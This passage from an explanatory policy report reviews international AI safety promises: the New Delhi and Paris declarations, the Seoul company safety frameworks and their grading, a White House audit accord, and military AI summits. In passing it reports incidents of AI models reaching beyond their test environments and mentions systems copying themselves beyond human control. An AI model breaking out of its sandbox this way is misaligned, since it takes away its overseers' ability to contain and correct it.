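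The New Delhi promises are the easiest to mark as done, because India had delivered most of them by the day of the summit, but their value is the hardest to judge. The South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries, lists them in a May 2026 policy brief. They include a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses for others to copy, shared tools for making AI trustworthy, a network of scientific institutions and guiding principles on retraining workers. In the Declaration, governments only "take note" of most of these, which does not commit them to anything.

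In New Delhi, companies also promised to help people understand how AI is used in practice and to test their systems better in different languages and settings. Participants can report progress through the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework. One process rarely borrows another's monitoring in this way, and doing so saved India from having to build its own system. But reports under the Hiroshima framework are voluntary, and nobody checks them.

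### Did the Report change any decisions?

Governments and experts use the Report. For example, the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) page presents the second edition to Australian readers and lists the local organisations that contributed. Tanner and colleagues summarised a meeting in July 2026 at which unnamed participants saw growing agreement between international forums about the risks of AI. The participants partly credited this Report and the UN panel's report, which raise many of the same concerns, including biological risks, cyberattacks and disruption to jobs.

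That testimony is useful, but the agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. The participants were also describing how people talk about risk, which could change without any government changing a law or a budget.

California offers a more concrete example. Experts appointed by the state's governor cited the International AI Safety Report in their June 2025 report on policy for advanced AI. Three months later the governor signed SB 53, a law that draws on their advice and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. So there is a documented path from the Report to a binding law. But the idea for such a law plainly didn't come from the Report, because the state's legislature had already passed a stricter bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed before the first full edition of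 the Report came out. At most, the Report helped the second attempt by giving the state's experts an authoritative source for claims that companies had disputed.

Proof that the Report influenced policy would require more than a footnote, such as an official explaining that a particular finding had changed a decision, or a draft changing after publication in a way that matched only the Report. The summit declarations offer little of either. If anything, they moved away from the Report's subject as the Report became better known. The Report continued to cover severe risks, while the hosts in Paris and New Delhi shifted the agenda towards access, investment and development.

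Governments might have paid less attention to those risks without the Report. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so it would be unfair to conclude that the Report had no effect. It may mostly influence decisions that leave little public record, such as whether a ministry hires technical staff. The evidence supports the modest claim that the Report gives officials a common set of facts and was cited in the lead-up to at least one law.

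### What changes when the host changes

The summit titles show how far each host could move the agenda. Britain held a "Safety Summit", South Korea dropped "Safety" from the title, France held an "Action Summit" and India held an "Impact Summit".

The New Delhi summit is the strongest argument for rotating hosts. More than half a million people attended in person, and the South Centre argues that India showed how developing countries' priorities, including affordable computing power, skills, and tools in more languages, could be central to talks that had tended to marginalise them. A permanent secretariat in London would probably have kept the summits focused on severe risks, and many of the governments that came to New Delhi would have had little reason to take part. A new host also has its reputation at stake, which can make it act quickly. Britain had an institute and a report to announce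 at Bletchley partly because it wanted its first summit to succeed.

Critics reply that the wider agenda crowded out the original one. After Paris, RUSI warned of an "AI safety winter" and thought political momentum had faded at the main event, though it saw progress at the side events and in the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. After New Delhi, the French safety group CeSIA made a similar complaint in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). The title mocks the seven themes India had used to organise the text.

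These positions are less opposed than they sound, because a host can add computing access to the agenda and still tell delegates what happened to the thresholds. But the summits have no founding document that requires a progress report, and a new host has little to gain from writing one. It would have to embarrass governments over promises made at another host's summit while seeking their endorsement.

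The promises that governments kept working on after the summits changed hosts tended to have staff and a budget outside the summits. Bengio's secretariat worked for a British institute regardless of what France or India put on the agenda, and the other institutes' own governments funded them. The thresholds depended on ministers returning to the subject. This pattern rests on only a few cases, and political difficulty may also explain it. Reports and research networks were politically easy for governments, while thresholds would eventually have required telling a company not to release a product, so work on them might well have stalled even with a permanent office.

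The South Centre proposes linking the summits to the UN's new AI panel and to the Global Dialogue, which is open to every member state. This would place the summit promises under more permanent institutions, although the UN has not tracked its own promises especially well. A smaller fix would be for each outgoing host to publish a list of what governments had promised and the status of each item. This would not require a treaty, and each host would only have to cover its own summit.

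### The Paris Call of November 2026

France returned to AI safety on 9 November 2026, outside the summit series. President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video, and issued the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its text is much closer to the concerns raised at Bletchley than to the statement France produced in 2025.

Published lists of the declaration's signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society organisations, including Bengio's LawZero. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day,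 adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

Canada noted that the Call remained open to new endorsements, which probably explains the extra governments but not the missing company. Britain's account of the meeting, the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), did not mention signing anything. The Dutch version of the Call and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent tasks, but the Canadian version does not. This one-word difference matters little in a non-binding text, but a shared commitment is harder to monitor when its signatories publish different versions.

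In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion.

Some of the promises are fairly concrete. Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers committed to mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments committed to offering secure channels through which employees and others can raise concerns without retaliation. Outsiders could at least check whether the repository and the channels exist.

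Other promises leave signatories a lot of leeway. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already allows some outside testing could comply without changing anything. The shutdown promise applies to operations within a developer's control, which excludes copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, which means little in a country whose authorities have none. On early warning, they agreed to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

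CeSIA said that the Call lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it had no shared risk limits. The Seoul thresholds left the same gap. Campaigners had asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, but the Call, issued less than two months before that date, contains none. It also sets no deadlines or review date and assigns none of the shared tasks to a particular body.

In the Call's defence, it got several of the most important developers to publicly accept shutdown mechanisms and a common approach to evaluation, only nine months after a summit that had hardly dealt with either. A firm text that no American company supported would have been less valuable. But France could have asked for one date, such as when the repository would open, without much risk of losing signatures.

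The signatories credited several earlier efforts, including the Hiroshima Process, the companies' commitments at Seoul and a September 2026 appeal for control of advanced models. They did not mention the International AI Safety Report or any of the declarations that governments had endorsed at the four summits, including France's own. The list is not meant to be complete, and the risks the Call singles out, from cyberattacks to loss of control, are also discussed in Bengio's report. Still, the omission is striking because Bengio's organisation supported the Call. The September appeal also shows how readily governments start afresh. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, but France was not among them. France had its own text seven weeks later.

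### Plans for 2027

Switzerland is due to host the next summit in the series in Geneva in 2027. It will have to decide whether to take up the New Delhi deliverables, the Paris Call, the unfinished thresholds or something new, and it has no obligation to account for any of them.

Britain meanwhile wants to pursue a global agreement on AI through a different forum, the G20, whose presidency it takes over in 2027. The G20 is a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker for such an agreement, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026), which cites Politico. By the end of November the plan was called the Manchester Compact. It would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, as well as for incident reporting and independent safety checks,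 according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

The G20 would bring in the two governments whose absence most weakens the Paris Call. But it works by consensus, so either of them could block the Compact or insist on vaguer wording. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers intend to seek international agreement before they introduce a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from members of parliament for stronger domestic oversight. An agreement would put British companies under rules similar to their competitors', but long talks would delay the one measure Britain could enforce by itself. Britain's presidency lasts a year, and the next chair will be free to choose other priorities.

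## The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul

Companies accepted a clearer task at the Seoul summit than governments, which never produced the shared risk thresholds they had promised there. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 AI developers each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Outsiders could check this promise because it specified who would publish what, and by when. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then had published a framework, and the total was still 12 that December.

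### What the companies agreed to

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, has eight numbered paragraphs under three headings. The longest part is about managing risk. Companies promise to assess their models before release and, "as appropriate", during training. They will set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below them, and describe what they will do if a model crosses one. If nothing can keep the risk below the threshold, they will not develop or deploy the model at all.

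Companies also agreed to assign staff and resources to this work and to be open about it. They may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, but they should share more detail with their home governments. They should also explain what part outsiders play in assessing their models and frameworks.

The text leaves companies some leeway. It covers only "frontier" models, those that match or exceed the most advanced, so a smaller developer could argue that it did not need to write a framework. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they publicly explain why. The text makes nobody responsible for checking whether the frameworks appeared or were any good.

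The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the first signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that officials were still adding names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

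### Who published

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 published frameworks as of March 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* list showed the same 12 in December.

| Result by December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
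| Something else published | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The total depends on what counts as a framework. METR counts any published policy for evaluating and managing severe risks from AI, whatever its length or quality. It leaves out IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework is for AI that runs on devices. Including them would raise the total to 14. Excluding drafts, 11 of the 20 companies had delivered by March 2025. The one draft on METR's list was xAI's, which the company finalised in August, six months late. A count made in March also doesn't show whether a framework was published just before the summit or a fortnight after it. Of the 16 original signatories, which had almost nine months to prepare, ten had published at least a draft.

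The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses information up to 3 June 2026, found that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had no published framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. So at least two of the missing six had apparently not kept their promise two years after signing. The institute did not assess the other four, and their position in late 2026 is uncertain.

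All three Chinese signatories are among the six, none of which faced a penalty. When Zhipu signed, its chief executive, Peng Zhang, called it "imperative" to prioritise robust safety measures. The Chinese developers may regard compliance with domestic rules as enough, a stance that the institute's reviewers criticised in Z.ai's case as "complete passivity". That would not explain why Mistral, a French company, also missed the deadline set for the Paris summit.

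### How graders scored the frameworks

A short, heavily qualified policy counts as published just as a detailed one does, so several groups have also examined the frameworks' content. METR compares the frameworks without scoring them. The common elements it describes are tests for severe risks, information security to protect the model, safeguards on its release and arrangements for accountability. The first three frameworks METR compared all considered whether AI could help people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. This kind of comparison helps identify shared practice, but it does not show whether a company's version is strong or weak.

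The most detailed evaluation of the companies' safety frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. They drew on established practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to write 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

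Each company received one of seven scores on each criterion, from 0 per cent if its framework did not mention the subject to 100 per cent if it covered it in an exemplary way. Definite commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers published a quotation and their reasons for each of the 780 scores, so companies and readers can see exactly where they disagree.

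The overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. The table lists them alongside the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades for the same subject.

| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 | Future of Life Institute grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
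| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | No framework | D- |
| Mistral AI | No framework | F |

The low scores partly reflect the benchmark, since AI developers have had only a few years to build what airlines and nuclear operators built over decades. But a company that copied the best provision any rival had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies lacking provisions that at least one competitor had already adopted.

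The companies scored lowest on having a process to find risks that nobody has thought of yet, with almost all scoring zero. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. This falls short of the Seoul commitments, in which the signatories agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

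The frameworks also provided for little independent oversight. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to an executive risk officer.

### One score worked through

Meta scored highest on risk modelling, at 41 per cent. Risk modelling means setting out, step by step, how a model's abilities could lead to a particular harm. Stelling and colleagues looked for a commitment to do this and examples of the results.

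Meta's framework commits the company to mapping the causal pathways to each catastrophic outcome it wants to prevent, and gives scenarios. In one, an AI system breaks into a well-defended corporate network that has up-to-date software and multi-factor authentication, and completes the whole attack without human help. An outsider can work out from this roughly what Meta ought to test for before it releases a model.

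Meta lost marks because, like every other company, it did not publish estimates of how likely or severe each scenario was. No company scored above 10 per cent for feeding red-teaming results back into its risk models. Meta's score of 41 must be an average across several items, since 41 is not one of the seven possible scores. Meta presumably scored well on scenarios and poorly on these two points.

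Meta earned this score by describing much of a sensible process, but the score doesn't measure whether Meta picked the right scenarios or whether its staff run good tests for them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that all their scores have this limit. They also point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results, although xAI had committed in its framework to sharing such results.

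### Other gradings, and the case against them

The Future of Life Institute collects evidence on 37 indicators, only four of which concern safety frameworks. A panel of seven outside experts uses this evidence to grade the companies. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages their grades. In July 2026, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

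The two gradings agree on which companies lead, but they are not independent. The institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for frameworks and some of its evidence, though the institute's own panel did the scoring. Their methods can explain where they differ. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because they read only the frameworks, and DeepMind's had more discretionary wording. The panel gave Z.ai a D- although the company had not published a framework, largely in recognition of the Chinese rules it operates under, so a grade does not prove that a company has a written framework.

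*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found similar unevenness in an earlier set of promises, which companies made from July 2023. The paper scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files that make up a trained model, though a company may guard its weights well and have good reason not to describe how.

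The same objection applies to grading companies' safety frameworks. A company with strong internal practices and a short public document will score worse than one with weak practices and a detailed document. Detailed public commitments can also expose a company to legal claims. Companies made a related complaint to the OECD about ranking their Hiroshima reports. Stelling and colleagues accept that some companies may do more than they disclose, but reply that legal exposure is part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide.

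Cohere makes a different objection in its framework. It declines to cover AI systems that act or copy themselves beyond human control because it says research into the likelihood of such harm lacks "methodological maturity". Cohere's low score partly reflects this disagreement about evidence. But companies promised at Seoul to set thresholds before a danger arrives, and waiting for mature studies of a new danger could mean waiting until someone has been harmed.

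SaferAI also has a conflict of interest in one case, because it helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that it then ranked third. Its researchers disclose this, and the published reasoning lets others check the score, but it would have been better for someone else to rate G42's framework.

### What companies have changed since 2025

The frameworks change over time. Anthropic issued two revisions in the first half of 2025 and a third major version in February 2026, and had reached version 3.4 by November, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Any score therefore applies only to the version that was graded, which for Stelling and colleagues' score of Anthropic was the version of May 2025.

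Some revisions added substance. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) and the company's internal use of models before release. Meta gave more detail on how it identifies risks. Anthropic's framework now commits the company to third-party audits.

Most importantly, though, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a red line. Some made a pause depend on what their competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

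xAI loosened its thresholds before it had even finished its framework. The draft contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version of August 2025. A month earlier it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the limits in the draft. xAI may have had technical reasons for the change, but an outsider will naturally suspect that it moved the limit because its model had passed it.

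A serious argument for making a pause conditional is that a careful developer that stops alone may lose influence over the technology without making anyone safer. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on several companies in several countries stopping together, on terms that others could verify. The institute notes that nobody has defined what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

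The Seoul text has no such condition. The signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, whatever their rivals were doing. They could change their approach, but only if they publicly explained why. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and without change logs it is hard to tell an honest correction from a weaker commitment. On a strict reading, an unexplained weakening breaks the Seoul promise even though the company's framework still counts as published.

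### Did the promise produce the frameworks?

Some of the frameworks would have existed without the Seoul commitments. Six companies published outlines of their safety policies for the Bletchley summit in 2023, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies before they signed at Seoul. The commitments turned what these three were already doing into a common standard.

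The timing of the other nine frameworks suggests that the deadline had an effect. They all appeared between the announcement in May 2024 and March 2025, and no other signatory published a first framework in the rest of 2025. If the companies had been working to their own timetables, the publications would probably have been more spread out. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had already written outlines for Bletchley, so the deadline may only have sped up work already under way. It may have mattered more to companies such as Naver and G42, which had written none.

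Companies chose whether to sign, and those already willing to write a framework risked the least by promising one. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published a framework. This is consistent with the promise having made a difference, but equally consistent with signing and publishing both reflecting a company's general attitude to disclosure.

Law is the other possible cause. Developers that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must give a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 also requires a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for violations, but it dates from September 2025, too late to explain the first versions. The EU code was still a draft when the Paris summit met, but some companies may already have been preparing for it.

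The laws better explain the frameworks that came later. The Future of Life Institute says five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as European and American compliance dates approached. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework in December 2025, alongside its voluntary one.

The voluntary frameworks and the laws probably influenced each other. According to Stelling and colleagues, legislators used the frameworks as a point of reference, and it was easier to require a document that a dozen companies had already shown they could write. If so, the Seoul promise may have mattered most as a trial run for legislation. However, the fines that give companies a reason to follow their own frameworks also give them a reason to promise less in them.

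### The newest pledges

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is named after his administration's new term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, though *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) listed Musk's company as xAI. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

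The two-page text calls for four layers of checks. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team to verify that the controls work. It should also have an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed. The controls should also stop models from gaining access to computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

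The accord had no dates at first. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that officials and the companies agreed on some dates on 3 December.

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for introducing technical controls |
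| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check compliance |

Unlike the Paris Call of the previous month, the accord sets deadlines, and they are much tighter than Seoul's. The last item, the board meeting, is softer than the others because the companies only "will aim" to hold it, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

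The accord addresses one of the frameworks' weakest areas. Many companies scored zero on internal audit and independent oversight in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute was still asking Google DeepMind and Meta for audit arrangements in July 2026. If the auditors are competent and have the access they need, they could determine whether companies follow their frameworks, which graders outside the companies can't do.

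But the deadlines are for starting the work, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Only one of the five commitments, the roadmap, explicitly calls for an announcement, so a company could hire an auditor on time and keep all the findings private. At Seoul, companies promised a public document, so METR could count how many had published one. A journalist checking the accord in February 2027 may have to rely on the companies' word for several items.

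The accord also doesn't cover the companies in China, France and the United Arab Emirates that promised a framework at Seoul but did not publish one. All six signatories, counting SpaceX as xAI, had already published theirs. Microsoft and Amazon are not signatories either.

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are much less demanding. King Charles had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland that September, and the Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles call for AI that benefits both humans and nature, treat care with the most advanced systems as common sense, and keep humans answerable for the most serious decisions.

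None of that has a deadline or a measure. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes the aim as to set out human values and limits that people can judge their choices against, without prescribing a regulatory system. For that purpose, the principles may be useful to a company's board or a minister facing a new problem. The foundation says that people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed, but it doesn't present them as signatories, so there is no list of companies to hold to the text.

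## The commission report and summit plans on military AI

The UN's AI panel and Global Dialogue cover only civilian uses, and armed forces are at most a side issue in the other processes described so far. Governments have discussed military AI at a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). These produced three legally non-binding documents, a Call to Action at The Hague in 2023, a Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024 and Pathways to Action in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. An expert commission reported before the A Coruña summit. Governments took up much of its practical advice for armed forces but none of its proposals for binding agreements or permanent institutions. Fewer countries endorsed Pathways to Action than either earlier document.

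### A summit that created its own experts

The series grew out of a more ambitious idea, a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. The Dutch parliament passed a motion in 2021 calling on the government to work on one, according to Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The eventual result was a summit, which the Netherlands hosted with South Korea in February 2023. It dealt with all military uses of AI, while separate UN talks continued on binding rules for autonomous weapons. Much of the 25-point Call to Action from REAIM (2023) consists of points that governments "recognise" or actions they "invite" others to take. The governments also admitted that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what military AI will lead to.

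The Dutch foreign ministry also used the summit to launch the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister, agreed in early 2024 to chair the commission, but it did not meet until that July. When governments issued the Blueprint in Seoul two months later, they could only acknowledge that the commission existed. The commission published its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), a year after the Blueprint it might have informed.

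Like the EU's expert group, the commission reported too late for one plan, but this did limited damage because the commission had another summit to aim for. It could also take the principles agreed at The Hague and Seoul as given and concentrate on how armed forces should apply them. Some of its members had attended the Seoul summit and may have shared their ideas informally with the drafters.

The commission had 31 expert advisers and 18 members, including computer scientists, lawyers and specialists in military strategy. Its secretariat was at a Dutch think tank, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. The commission invited comments on drafts twice in 2025, and thanked ministries from Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom for theirs. All six governments later endorsed the Pathways, but they were probably among the most committed to the process already,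 so this doesn't show that reading the drafts persuaded them.

### What governments took from the report

The commission hoped the third summit would produce a "Plan for Action". In the 28-paragraph Pathways, REAIM governments only "take note of" the report, though they single out its emphasis on responsibility by design, which means building legal and ethical safeguards into a system from the start. The table compares five of the commission's recommendations with the text of the Pathways.

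| The commission's advice, 2025 | Pathways to Action, 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt responsibility by design | Develop and promote a "responsible by design" approach | Adopted |
| Keep audit trails that log training data, software changes and the points at which humans intervene | Keep audit trails and documentation, with ways to report incidents | Adopted without the detail |
| Negotiate a legally binding agreement to prevent military AI incidents | Consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis | Diluted |
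| Agree, at a legally binding level, to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control | Nothing | Absent |
| Set up a cycle of self-assessment and peer review for states and their armed forces | Nothing | Absent |

*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, found only two of the commission's five core recommendations in the Pathways. The missing three are the nuclear commitment, a permanent dialogue on military AI and a central network of experts. But this count understates the commission's influence, because governments took up more of its detailed guidance. It advised industry to address design issues around "human-machine interaction, user interfaces, and experiences" in "proactive ways", and governments invited industry to do almost exactly this, in very similar words. Audit trails and responsibility by design were also new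 in 2026, but training and testing had already appeared in the Blueprint, so their inclusion is poor evidence that anyone followed the report.

The incident agreement would have been a larger step. The commission modeled it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft after a series of accidents. The commission argues that the 1972 agreement worked because it dealt with one specific way the two sides could have started a war that neither wanted. An AI version would include some openness about military systems in peacetime. Governments reduced the proposal to voluntary confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information on national policies "where consistent with national security".

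The nuclear omission is harder to explain. RSIS says that nuclear-armed states would not want any conditions on how they deploy their arsenals, and notes that all of them voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear risks. That is a good explanation for avoiding a binding agreement, but not for dropping the principle altogether. Governments called it "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in decisions on using nuclear weapons in the Blueprint from REAIM (2024), which Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States endorsed. The drafters in 2026 may have thought the Blueprint already covered the point, since the Pathways build on it. They may also have wanted to avoid an argument.

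Governments had removed a similar idea from UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics. The military version would have been even more sensitive because it would have compared armed forces.

The commission is partly to blame for how little of this anyone can check. It set no deadlines for its recommendations and mostly addressed them to "states" in general. Its nuclear recommendation is also muddled, because the commission demands a legally binding commitment but then accepts national policy declarations as a way to pursue it. In the Pathways, governments encouraged one another to designate a national focal point for responsible military AI, such as a chief responsible AI officer. This is one of the easiest ideas in the document to check, since an outsider could count how many governments have done so, but it is not among the commission's recommendations.

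### Who endorsed each text

| Summit | Governments attending | Governments endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 80 | 57 to just over 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Over 90 | 61 at the close, later 63 | Endorsed | Did not |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 on the day, 45 by July | Did not | Did not |

The figures for The Hague vary by source. Dutch foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra announced more than 60 countries in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 the following month, and the commission later gave 58. The figure for the close of the Seoul summit is from the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), and the latest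 count for A Coruña is from the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Whichever figures are used, the share of attending governments that endorsed fell from around three quarters at The Hague to about two thirds in Seoul and just over half in A Coruña.

The major powers have said little about why they stayed out. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported that at The Hague, China recommended working through the UN and the United States proposed its own framework. Both still endorsed the Call to Action. Russia was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that did not. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reported that China sent a delegation to Seoul and joined the ministerial dialogue but did not support the Blueprint. China's preference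 for the UN may have contributed, but it had the same preference a year earlier and still endorsed the Call to Action. Dawn's report from A Coruña, which drew on Reuters, included no explanation from the United States or China.

### Does specific text cost signatures?

Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told reporters at A Coruña that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but are afraid to accept them if their adversaries do not.

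The texts became more specific about training. In 2023 governments recognised that personnel should "sufficiently understand" the AI they use, which would require education and training. In 2024 they committed to further discussion of measures such as "comprehensive training programs". In 2026 they called for a structured training phase before anyone uses a system in operations.

Even so, the endorsement numbers only partly support the idea that more detailed texts win less support. In *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, Lee described the 2024 guidelines as more practical than those of 2023, yet the number of endorsements held steady or rose slightly. China dropped out that year, which is better evidence for the idea, but it is only one country. Endorsements fell sharply in 2026. That year's text was more detailed on training and audit trails, but it no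 longer included the nuclear principle, and governments had qualified many of its steps with phrases such as "where appropriate".

Much else had changed between Seoul and A Coruña, including the American administration. The one that took office in January 2025 was warier of such texts, as it had shown in Paris. But both it and China endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in the same month as the A Coruña summit. The New Delhi text was vaguer, which supports the idea of a trade, but it was also about civilian AI, so the two countries may have endorsed it because of its subject rather than its wording.

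Strained alliances are another likely cause. Several delegates told reporters at A Coruña that tensions between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS lists Greenland, the war in Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies among the disputes. Most EU members endorsed the Pathways, but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland are missing from Spain's list. All four rely heavily on American protection against Russia, so they may have wanted to please Washington. However, Finland, Norway and Ukraine are on the list, and the four missing countries might instead have faced Brekelmans's dilemma and been reluctant to limit their own forces while Russia rearms.

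RSIS also thinks that governments lost momentum because the summit, originally due in the second half of 2025, was late. It rejects the suggestion that UN resolutions on military AI drew support away, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored those too. But a government could still conclude that voting for a UN resolution was enough.

Given Afina's testimony, specific wording probably kept some governments from signing in 2026, but it is unlikely to account for the whole drop in signatures. Three summits are too few to separate the causes. Successive drafts would be better evidence, particularly if they showed that a government withdrew its support after a particular paragraph was added.

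### What endorsing governments did next

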